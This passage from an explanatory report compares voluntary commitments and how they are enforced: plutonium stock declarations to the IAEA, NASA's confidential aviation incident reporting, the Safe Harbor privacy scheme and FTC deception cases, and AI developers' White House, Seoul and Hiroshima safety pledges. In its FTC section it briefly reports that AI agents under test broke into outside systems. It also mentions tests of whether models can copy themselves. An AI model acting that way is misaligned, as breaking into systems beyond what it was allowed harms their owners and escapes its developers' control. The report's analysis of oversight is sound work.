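The nine governments' Guidelines cover safe handling, physical protection and exports. They also commit each government to publish an annual statement of its holdings on a standard form. Four lines cover plutonium in stores at reprocessing plants, in manufacture, in finished fuel, and anywhere else. Each figure gives the stock on 31 December, rounded to 100 kilograms, with the previous year's figure in brackets. Further lines show how much belongs to foreign owners and how much the country keeps abroad.

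A second form gives an estimate of the plutonium still inside spent fuel, but China did not promise this estimate in its note. The Guidelines cover civil plutonium and any military plutonium that a government has declared surplus, but not plutonium in weapons programmes.

The Guidelines do not provide for outside checks of the statements. The IAEA sends each statement to its member states and publishes it online. Separately, the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear authority, inspect some of the same plutonium under binding safeguards agreements.

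The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, compiles the declarations, including the highly enriched uranium (HEU) figures that some states volunteer. According to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), the states declared about 379 tonnes of plutonium at the end of 2024, and only about 146 tonnes were under international safeguards.

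### Missing and late reports

China sent its last declaration in September 2017. The IAEA's covering note, *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017), described China as reporting "in keeping with its commitment" under the Guidelines. By 2 March 2026, China had not submitted any of its reports for 2017 to 2024, according to IPFM.

Outsiders could not tell at first that China had stopped reporting, because it had been late before. China sent its figures for 2008 and 2009 together in December 2010, according to the IAEA's dated list of declarations, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium*. In a December 2019 update to *2017 civilian plutonium declarations submitted to IAEA* (2018), IPFM still wrote that China had "not yet" submitted its 2017 report.

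The United States has also missed years. It sent its figures for 2017 in August 2019, and the IAEA list contains no American report for 2019. It skipped its 2023 report, but its 2024 report included some of the missing figures. The form has a column for the previous year's figures, so a state that misses one report can fill much of the gap with the next.

A state may have sent its report to the IAEA even if the report is not on the agency's website. IPFM's *Civilian plutonium declarations for 2023* (2025) records that the United Kingdom sent its 2023 report in September 2024, but the IAEA did not put it online until June 2025. The British nuclear regulator had already published the figures.

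The Guidelines set no deadline for reports, no penalty for stopping, and no power for the IAEA to demand a missing one. The other eight states all reported for the end of 2024, so the arrangement continued despite China's failure to report, but they had no agreed way to respond to it. Anyone can see that a report is missing, so p in p × C > G is close to 1, and the promise did not bind because C was small.

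### What outsiders learned

The declarations let outsiders follow changes that governments could otherwise have kept secret. France's own stock grew by 3 tonnes in 2024, to 99.25 tonnes, and Russia's grew from 64.9 to 66.1 tonnes. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that the world has about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, about 430 tonnes of it not directly available for weapons. The declarations cover most of that 430 tonnes.

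Outsiders now have to rely on indirect evidence about China's civil plutonium. The last figure China declared was 40.9 kilograms, up from 13.8 kilograms at the end of 2010, according to IPFM's *Countries* page. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, estimates that China's civil plants could supply plutonium for about 100 warheads a year in the 2020s and about 200 a year from the 2030s, if China disregarded the political risks. These figures are for potential supply, and nobody outside China knows how much plutonium the plants have separated.

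*China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor* (Zhang, 2026) shows the limits of satellite images. Breeder reactors can produce more plutonium than they consume. China has not announced the start of the second of two breeder reactors at Xiapu, but Chinese sources suggest that it began trial operation in autumn 2026. Thermal satellite images from October are consistent with this, but the two reactors discharge their cooling water at the same place, so warm water does not show which of them is running.

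China stopped reporting its civil plutonium stocks while it was expanding its capacity to produce plutonium, when its figures would have been most informative. Its earlier reports are weak evidence that its promise to report ever constrained it, because it held only a few dozen kilograms then and declaring them revealed little.

States that do report their plutonium stocks give their critics material to use against them. In October 2026 the secretary general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association used Japan's published figures to argue that its 44.4 tonnes of plutonium would be enough for several thousand warheads, according to 1news.az's Russian-language article *Пекин бьёт тревогу из-за ядерного потенциала Токио*. JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association, points out that the country has published its figures every year since 1994.

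### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

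The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and offered to waive some penalties for people who used it. Many in aviation were uneasy about sending the FAA such reports. William Reynard, then director of the programme's successor, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people hesitate to describe their own errors to an authority that can discipline them.

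The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA helps fund the system but does not see who files a report unless it involves a crime or accident.

### From a report to a safety alert

Anyone may file a report, online or by post. Most come from pilots, and others from air traffic controllers, flight attendants, dispatchers and mechanics. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts with aviation experience read each report within five working days. If a report describes a crime, NASA sends it, with the names, to the Department of Justice and the FAA. It sends accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents.

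For any other report, an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then date-stamps the strip containing the reporter's name, returns it, and keeps no copy. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved, including company names, and NASA eventually destroys the original report.

If a report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can fix it, such as an airport or an FAA office, but NASA cannot order a fix. In 2023, for example, it passed on a report that a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart showed different directions for the same holding pattern, in which aircraft circle while they wait. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and said the charts should be correct by 5 October.

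The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. It has taken in over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. NASA (2016) counted replies to 42 percent of the 2,212 alerts issued from 2006 to 2015, although an organisation could have fixed a hazard without replying.

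### Protection from penalties

People who report aviation incidents get two kinds of protection. First, since 1979 a federal regulation has barred the FAA from using a report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident.

The second covers the reporter if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the pilot meets the conditions in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The violation must be inadvertent, involve no crime or accident, and not show that the pilot is unqualified. The pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years and must prove, with the dated strip, that the report was sent within ten days of the violation or of the date when the pilot should have known about it.

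The FAA narrowed the original waiver in 1979 after a period of controversy. Reynard thought that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system, because the FAA also needed to enforce its rules.

### Candour and punishment

A hypothetical example shows why it matters who receives a report. Suppose a pilot accidentally flies at the wrong altitude, a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000, and the FAA has a 10 percent chance of finding out without a report. If the pilot says nothing, the expected cost is $2,000. If the pilot confesses to the FAA without protection and is certain to be suspended, the cost is $20,000. If the pilot reports to NASA and meets the conditions for protection, the cost is zero.

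The waiver is worth $2,000 to this pilot only because the FAA sometimes catches and punishes people. If it never did, the pilot would gain nothing personally by reporting, though many people might still report to prevent accidents. Reynard considered the ban on using the reports essential, but thought a system might succeed without the waiver.

Some evidence suggests that people are honest with NASA about their own mistakes. Reynard found that more than 70 percent of roughly the first 297,000 reports described human errors, and that most reporters admitted their own. Because reporting was voluntary, the figure does not show how many people made a mistake and did not report it.

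To encourage this candour, NASA deletes the airline's name, so nobody can use a report to show that a particular airline broke a particular promise. The FAA has to find violations through its own inspections and investigations instead. The laws that require AI developers to report incidents face the same conflict between candour and enforcement, since a company that expects a penalty has a reason to describe an incident as minor.

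Some airlines use an arrangement between these two. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which FAA inspectors, the airline and a union review employees' reports and address problems through corrective action, such as retraining, instead of punishment. Because the regulator sees the reports, employees have to trust it not to punish them for what they disclose.

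### Why the reports cannot measure incident rates

The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and how often people report them. Suppose people report 200 of 1,000 incidents one year. The next year there are 800 incidents, but a union campaign persuades people to report 300 of them. Reports have risen by 50 percent although incidents have fallen by 20 percent.

The FAA explains that people report at different rates depending on whether they know about the system, how serious they think an incident was, and whether they want protection from a penalty. The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights, so the drop does not mean that each flight became safer.

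NASA's public database has a further bias because analysts choose which reports to include. The Flight Safety Foundation estimated that they included only 13 percent of reports from 2008 to 2011. Analysts may include more reports of the types of incidents they consider important, which would make those types look more common.

NASA tried to measure rates separately by surveying more than 29,000 pilots between 2001 and 2004. It asked them how many hours they had flown and how many incidents they had seen, which in principle gives incidents per hour. *Aviation Safety* (2009), by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found the project's design appropriate but identified problems with sampling. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that nobody should use the data to measure rates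 or trends.

### What makes a declaration checkable

The plutonium declarations are easier to check than the aviation reports because they use fixed units and dates, and sometimes a second government reports on the same material. Japan keeps most of its plutonium in the United Kingdom and France. It publishes how much it has in each country, and each host reports how much foreign plutonium it holds in total. These are the figures that IPFM compiled for the end of 2024, in tonnes:

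| Host | Japan's plutonium there, according to Japan | All foreign plutonium there, according to the host | Left for other owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 21.713 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| France | 14.079 | 14.45 | 0.4 |

If Japan claimed to have 16 tonnes of plutonium in France, that figure would conflict with the French total. This comparison works only because both countries count on the same day. If Japan counted in December and France in March, a shipment in between could explain any difference. The form also has a line for plutonium in transit, so a cargo at sea is not left out of both countries' figures.

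Prose accounts of safety practices, such as those AI developers submit under the Hiroshima reporting framework, give outsiders much less to compare. Aviation reports are also mostly prose, but a second source can correct them. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data. NASA also combines several people's reports of the same event into one record.

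Declarations of plutonium that never leaves its owner's territory often can't be checked against a second source. The United Kingdom owns 116.8 tonnes, the largest declared stock, and IPFM does not list any of it among the material under international safeguards. Even where a second source exists, the form rounds to the nearest 100 kilograms, so a comparison could reveal a missing tonne but not the loss of the few kilograms needed for a crude warhead.

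## Self-certified privacy promises and the US Federal Trade Commission

American companies that receive Europeans' personal data have made a privacy promise that no law required. China's plutonium declarations were also voluntary, and it could stop them without penalty, but the companies can't break their promise as freely. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can use a general law against deceiving consumers to act against companies that make the promise falsely. Several commentators think the same law could apply to AI developers' safety promises.

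EU law restricts sending personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately, and the United States regulates privacy more loosely than the EU. This created a trade problem, which led the European Commission and the US Department of Commerce to agree in 2000 on Safe Harbor, a scheme of self-certified privacy promises. Connolly (2008), in *The US Safe Harbor*, describes it as an uneasy compromise between European legislation and the self-regulation that the United States preferred.

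### Joining the list

Safe Harbor had seven privacy principles, such as telling people what data a company collects and letting them opt out. To join, a company only had to declare that it followed them, according to Quartz's *Hundreds of American companies are lying about data privacy*. It renewed the declaration every year, and the Commerce Department published a list of members. No outsider had to check what the company did with the data. Each company chose a dispute service to hear customers' complaints.

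According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S.-EU Safe Harbor List*, a company could leave the list at any time but still had to apply the principles to data it had received as a member. A company that persistently broke the principles lost the scheme's benefits. If an enforcement body found that a company had done so, the company had to tell the department, and failing to do so could violate the federal law against false statements to the government.

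The Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbor in 2016, and the Data Privacy Framework followed in 2023. Both kept the annual self-certification and the public list. The Data Privacy Framework had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). A complaint goes first to the company, then to the dispute service and finally to binding arbitration. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the Commerce Department, said a company would have to ignore all of these steps before a complaint reached the FTC.

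### What counts as deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception in a policy statement. Suppose a payroll company states on its website that it belongs to Safe Harbor, although its certification lapsed two years ago.

First, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers. The website's statement is false, and the FTC does not have to find anyone who believed it. Second, the FTC looks at the statement from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably, or of a reasonable member of the target audience if the company aims at a particular group. A European firm looking for a payroll supplier would reasonably assume that the membership was current.

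Third, the statement must be material, meaning it is likely to affect the customer's choice. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that a business would not advertise something it thought customers didn't care about.

The FTC can prove that a company falsely claims membership by comparing its website with the public list of members. Proving that a current member ignores people who opt out is much harder, because the evidence is in the company's own systems.

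### Lapsed memberships and FTC cases

For years, hardly anyone checked companies' self-certified promises, even where checking was easy. Connolly, a director of the Australian consultancy Galexia, downloaded the Safe Harbor list in October 2008 and found 1,597 entries, of which only 1,109 were current, distinct members that handled European data. Of these, 348 met the basic requirements of the one principle he tested, on enforcement and disputes.

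Some of his tests were strict. He failed 107 companies for choosing arbitration services that charged customers hundreds of dollars an hour, and 151 because people had to contact them or enter a password to see their privacy policy. But even if all of these had passed, at most 606 companies would have done so, a little over half of the current members.

Connolly also found 206 companies whose websites claimed a membership they did not have. More than half of the claims were over a year out of date, and one dated from 2003. Private seal programmes had certified 36 of the 206 as current members. Connolly saw no sign that US authorities had acted on any of this.

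In October 2009 the FTC announced settlements with six companies over lapsed certifications. The companies agreed not to misrepresent their membership of any privacy or security programme (Hunton Privacy Blog, 2009). In January 2014 the FTC settled with twelve more, including internet providers and National Football League teams (Kelley Drye, *FTC Targets Multiple Industries in International Safe Harbor Enforcement Actions*, 2014). It also brought cases against MySpace, Google and Facebook. Galexia (2013) found some improvement in compliance and enforcement since Connolly's first study. But Connolly told a European Parliament committee in October 2013 that about one in seven claims of membership was false (EUobserver, *Hundreds of US companies make false data protection claims*).

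If the six companies that faced cases in 2009 were all among the 206 false claimants Connolly counted, a false claimant's chance of facing a case that year was about 3 percent. If a hypothetical case cost the company $100,000 in legal fees and lost business, the expected cost of a false claim would be about $2,900, which may be less than the cost of complying with the principles. Section 5 generally provides no fine for a first deceptive statement. The FTC can seek a fine when a company breaks a final FTC order, and in 2014 the maximum was $16,000 per violation. Anyone with a web browser could have detected the false claims, but they cost the companies little because the FTC seldom acted and a first case usually ended in a promise to stop.

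### The certifier that skipped its checks

TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to show visitors they met certain privacy standards, including Safe Harbor's. It told the public that it recertified every holder annually. In 2014, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these recertifications between 2006 and January 2013, and that it had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

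TRUSTe settled for $200,000, less than $200 for each recertification it had skipped, when a seal cost up to $7,999 a year. The order, which the FTC (2015) made final the following March, prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process or giving clients the means to mislead people. A certifier can therefore be liable for deceiving the public about how it checks, even if no one proves that a certified site did something wrong. TÜV Rheinland's case over PIP implants took the French courts a decade because they had to decide what a careful auditor would have examined. The FTC only had to compare TRUSTe's public description of its work with what it did.

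Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, examined whether sites with a seal were more trustworthy, using a sample of about half a million of the most popular sites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

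Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4 percent were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without one. Edelman's counts imply that 0.38 percent of untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.17 percent of trustworthy ones, so seeing the seal should have made a visitor more suspicious.

Edelman calls this adverse selection. If a certifier checks little, its seal is most useful to sites that need help looking honest. Chemical companies with high emissions may have joined Responsible Care for the same reason. The gap between certified and uncertified sites remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or email forms, which can fail in more ways. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 had led it to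 require a change from a member.

A rival, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in more detail, and only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy. That rate is lower than the average for uncertified sites, although the sample is too small to rule out chance. BBBOnLine's checks were slow, and it closed the programme to new applicants after few sites joined.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an early version of the study, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to change something first. The study and TRUSTe could both be right, because a site can rewrite its privacy policy to satisfy TRUSTe and still send hundreds of emails a week, which TRUSTe's rules allowed. SiteAdvisor did not measure whether sites followed their privacy policies, so the study is better evidence about what visitors wrongly inferred from the seal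 than about whether sites broke their promises.

### Why the EU's court struck down two versions

The CJEU struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and the Privacy Shield in 2020, both times after complaints by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. In the first case, the court objected that the European Commission had approved the scheme without establishing that American law limited the authorities' access to Europeans' data. In the second, it objected again to surveillance, and also to Europeans' lack of redress in American courts, as Next's *Le Data Privacy Framework remis en question par la fin de l’indépendance* recounts. Neither ruling was based on false claims by companies, and better compliance could not have saved either scheme, because companies don't control what their government does.

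The third version includes a new American review court for complaints about surveillance. In *Voici pourquoi le mécanisme de transfert des données vers les USA* (2023), the Brussels lawyer Etienne Wery predicted that the CJEU would probably strike this version down as well. However, the EU's General Court, which sits below the CJEU, upheld it in September 2025, according to Wery's *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (2025). Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who brought the case, appealed. Duball reported on 19 November 2026 that the CJEU had yet to rule, so the framework remains in force.

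The newest weakness of the EU-US data transfer framework is its reliance on the FTC. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove FTC commissioners without a specific reason (Mondaq's *Adekvansbeslutet för dataöverföringar mellan EU och USA utmanas*). EU law requires an independent authority to oversee data protection, and Schrems's organisation, noyb, counted 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision approving the framework. The European Data Protection Board asked the European Commission to review it. Greenstein sees no practical effect, because the FTC can still enforce companies' public commitments.

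### Applying the doctrine to AI developers

On 29 September 2026 leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes promises of internal controls and outside audits. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC can enforce such commitments. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord partly because making the promises public could let the FTC punish companies that break them.

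This would fit the part of AI enforcement that the FTC has kept. In 2024 the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake consumer reviews, and Rytr agreed not to offer a review-writing service. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. In July 2025 the Trump administration told the FTC to reconsider orders that unduly burdened AI innovation, and on 22 December, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set the Rytr order aside. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the FTC reasoned that the complaint did not allege that Rytr itself had deceived anyone.

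But the FTC continued to pursue companies that lied about their own products. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool made websites meet accessibility guidelines, and that Workado had to produce evidence for the advertised accuracy of its AI-text detector. A developer that falsely claimed to have tested a model for dangerous capabilities would be closer to accessiBe than to Rytr, since the false statement would be its own. Still, these cases concerned what a product could do for its buyers, not safety pledges.

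In July 2026 the FTC proposed to go further. Holland & Knight describes a draft policy under which an AI company could be deceiving users if it steers a system's answers towards undisclosed goals, because users reasonably expect the system to aim for accuracy. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compared the draft to the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers. If the FTC can treat an unstated expectation as a claim, an express safety promise should be easier to enforce.

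The FTC took a harder line after AI agents under test broke into outside systems. On 25 September Ferguson said he would resist describing agents as having "wills and desires of their own" and suggested that developers should answer for the harm their agents cause (Reuters, *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*). He wanted to use existing law. News of an FTC investigation came the day after the White House signing (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

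On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that they cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they did. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the investigation also covers METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, so the FTC may again examine a checker as well as the companies it checks. The demands gather evidence and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

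### Vague words, future promises and consumers' choices

A false claim of Safe Harbor membership is unusually easy to disprove. By contrast, the White House accord calls for "robust" internal controls, and the Cato Institute asks which agency or document would determine what counts as robust. The FTC generally does not pursue obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. A developer could argue that "we take safety seriously" is such an exaggeration, but "We tested this model for help with biological weapons before release" is a factual claim that can be checked.

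Promises about the future are harder to enforce. If a developer promises in January to test every model and skips a test in June, it can reply that the promise was sincere when made. The FTC's 1983 statement counts failing to perform promised services as a deceptive practice, but that most clearly covers services people have paid for. TRUSTe's mistake was to describe its annual checks in the present tense while it was skipping them. A developer that leaves a promise on its website after abandoning it would be in a similar position.

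A developer that openly withdraws its promise would be much safer from a deception claim, because its website would no longer mislead anyone. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that companies can withdraw from voluntary commitments whenever they want, as Google did when it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The deception doctrine therefore gives companies a reason to be honest about breaking a promise, but little reason to keep it. Safe Harbor partly solved this by applying its principles permanently to data that a company received while it was a member. An AI pledge could similarly be written to keep applying to any model released while the pledge was in force.

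The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. It doesn't need to prove that anyone relied on the promise, and it treats claims involving health or safety as material. But someone who pays for a chatbot to draft emails may never have heard of a pledge made at the White House, and might have bought the chatbot without it. The FTC would have a stronger case if the developer had repeated the pledge in its sales material, particularly to businesses that ask about safety before buying. People harmed by a model they never used are in a weaker position, since the developer may have told them nothing.

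Whether the FTC brings such a case now also depends more on politics, because after *Slaughter* the president who hosted the companies' signing can dismiss commissioners for pursuing those companies too aggressively or too weakly. The Cato Institute worries mainly about excessive enforcement, because the accord doesn't limit how the government may punish a company that doesn't meet its commitments.

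### Negligence and securities claims

Private lawsuits can also give a voluntary promise legal weight. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and often looks at what similar companies do. Wildeford, drawing on work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, explains that a safety practice that begins as a voluntary commitment can become common enough for courts to use as a benchmark.

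Suppose most frontier developers test models for the ability to write computer worms, but one skips the test and releases a model that helps someone build a worm. If the worm disabled a hospital's computers, the hospital could cite the other developers' testing as evidence of carelessness, even if the one that skipped it had promised nothing and the hospital had never heard of the pledges. The hospital would still have to prove that the test would have prevented the damage. Industry standards can also help defendants. King and Lenox noted that chemical companies could cite Responsible Care after an accident, and an AI developer that does little may look reasonable if the whole industry promises little.

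American securities law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling shares, so a developer that falsely told investors it had completed its promised safety tests could face a claim from the SEC or the investors. Unlike the FTC in a deception case, investors who sue for fraud generally have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. For widely traded shares, courts usually presume reliance because the market price reflects what companies say publicly, but investors in a private company normally have to prove it. A 1995 statute also protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with adequate warnings, so a promise to test future models would be a weaker basis for a claim than a false report that the tests had taken place.

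## The White House pledges of 2023, the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima reports

The FTC can hold companies only to promises they have made. AI developers made their first major promises to a government in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

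At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Since February 2025, the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large economies started in 2023, has also let companies report on how they manage AI risks. Governments did not appoint anyone to check whether companies keep to the White House pledges, the Seoul commitments or the Hiroshima process.

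### What the companies promised the White House

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the eight commitments in three pages:

| Subject | Promise |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts try to make models misbehave, for example by helping with weapons or hacking |
| Information sharing | Join a forum that shares information about risks and safety practices, and work with governments |
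| Model weights | Protect unreleased models against theft by outsiders and staff |
| Outside reports | Offer bounties or prizes to people who report weaknesses |
| AI-generated content | Develop watermarks or other marks of origin for audio and images |
| Public reporting | Publish each major new model's capabilities, limits and safety tests |
| Societal risks | Do research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy |
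| Social challenges | Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

These promises are soft on all three of Abbott and colleagues' dimensions. They create no legal obligation, no third party interprets them, and much of the wording is loose. For instance, companies commit "generally" to protecting children. The July text also applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not commit companies to testing a new model that was only as good as GPT-4. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, but the text does not specify who decides when that has happened.

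Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) noted that some of the promises called for outside oversight without saying who would do it. The pledges also set no penalty for breaking them. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, after Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises to President Biden. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, while OpenAI and IBM replied without answering the question. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally cancelled the pledges.

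### Scoring the pledges from public evidence

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to establish what the companies had done by splitting the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the White House text. For model weights, they looked for cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights.

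Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the promises.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent. The average was about 53 percent. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers.

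The companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average score of 17 percent and 11 companies at zero. One paragraph of the paper gives the average as 22.9 percent, but that would require 11 of the 48 available points, and the five companies that scored above zero earned at most two points each, or at most ten in total, so the figure cannot be right.

All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. Companies therefore did best where they gave up little by keeping the promise, as one would expect from the formula p × C > G.

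But these scores measure disclosure, and a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Anthropic was the only company that said it had an insider-threat programme, but the scores would be the same if seven others had one and didn't disclose it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep the way they guard their model weights private, since the details could help thieves.

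High scores can also be misleading. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-generated content, many of them because they made no audio or image models. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child exploitation.

A company could also meet the wording of a promise while doing very little. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a check one year after the first pledges, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that most companies were technically meeting most commitments. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, all offered bounties, but not for finding ways to get a model to help with misuse. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the White House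 text specifically mentions. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a broader scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside reviewers graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute acknowledges that it could not verify the companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful.

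According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns. This may have made the grades harsher. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who release their models' weights, because customers of such models can add their own safety controls.

Both groups of scorers are in the opposite position to TÜV Rheinland at PIP. The developers do not hire them, so they have little reason to be lenient, but they also have no right to enter the developers' premises.

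### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments were easier to check because they required each company to publish a document. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) first appeared on 21 May 2024 with 16 signatories, and later additions brought the number to 20.

Each company agreed to assess the risks of its most advanced models and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. A threshold might be that a model gives someone with basic training in biology substantial help in making a weapon. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or release the model. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments. Governments and companies agreed on this outline, but each company wrote its own thresholds, ran its own tests and decided what the results meant.

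The deadline was the next summit, in France in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. The references in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) list a 2024 framework from the South Korean company Naver and one from Cohere dated February 2025. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had still published nothing by November 2025. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Mistral and Z.ai, one of those three Chinese signatories, still had no published framework.

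As with China's plutonium declarations, anyone could see which frameworks were missing, but the commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline. Some places have since written the promise into law. California, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework.

It is harder to tell whether a company follows its framework. Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI read more than 100 pages of frameworks for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) and scored them at face value. They warn that this favours companies that write detailed promises over companies that take good precautions but describe them briefly. They did find one clear breach by xAI, which had promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them.

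The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. OpenAI's leaders could override the company's own Safety Advisory Group. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the decision to release a model. A company with such a framework can exceed its own threshold without breaking its commitments.

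### How Anthropic revised its own promise

Anthropic adopted a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. In earlier versions, it pledged to pause, whatever its competitors did, if its models approached danger thresholds before it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that unilateral pledge in Version 3.0, in February 2026.

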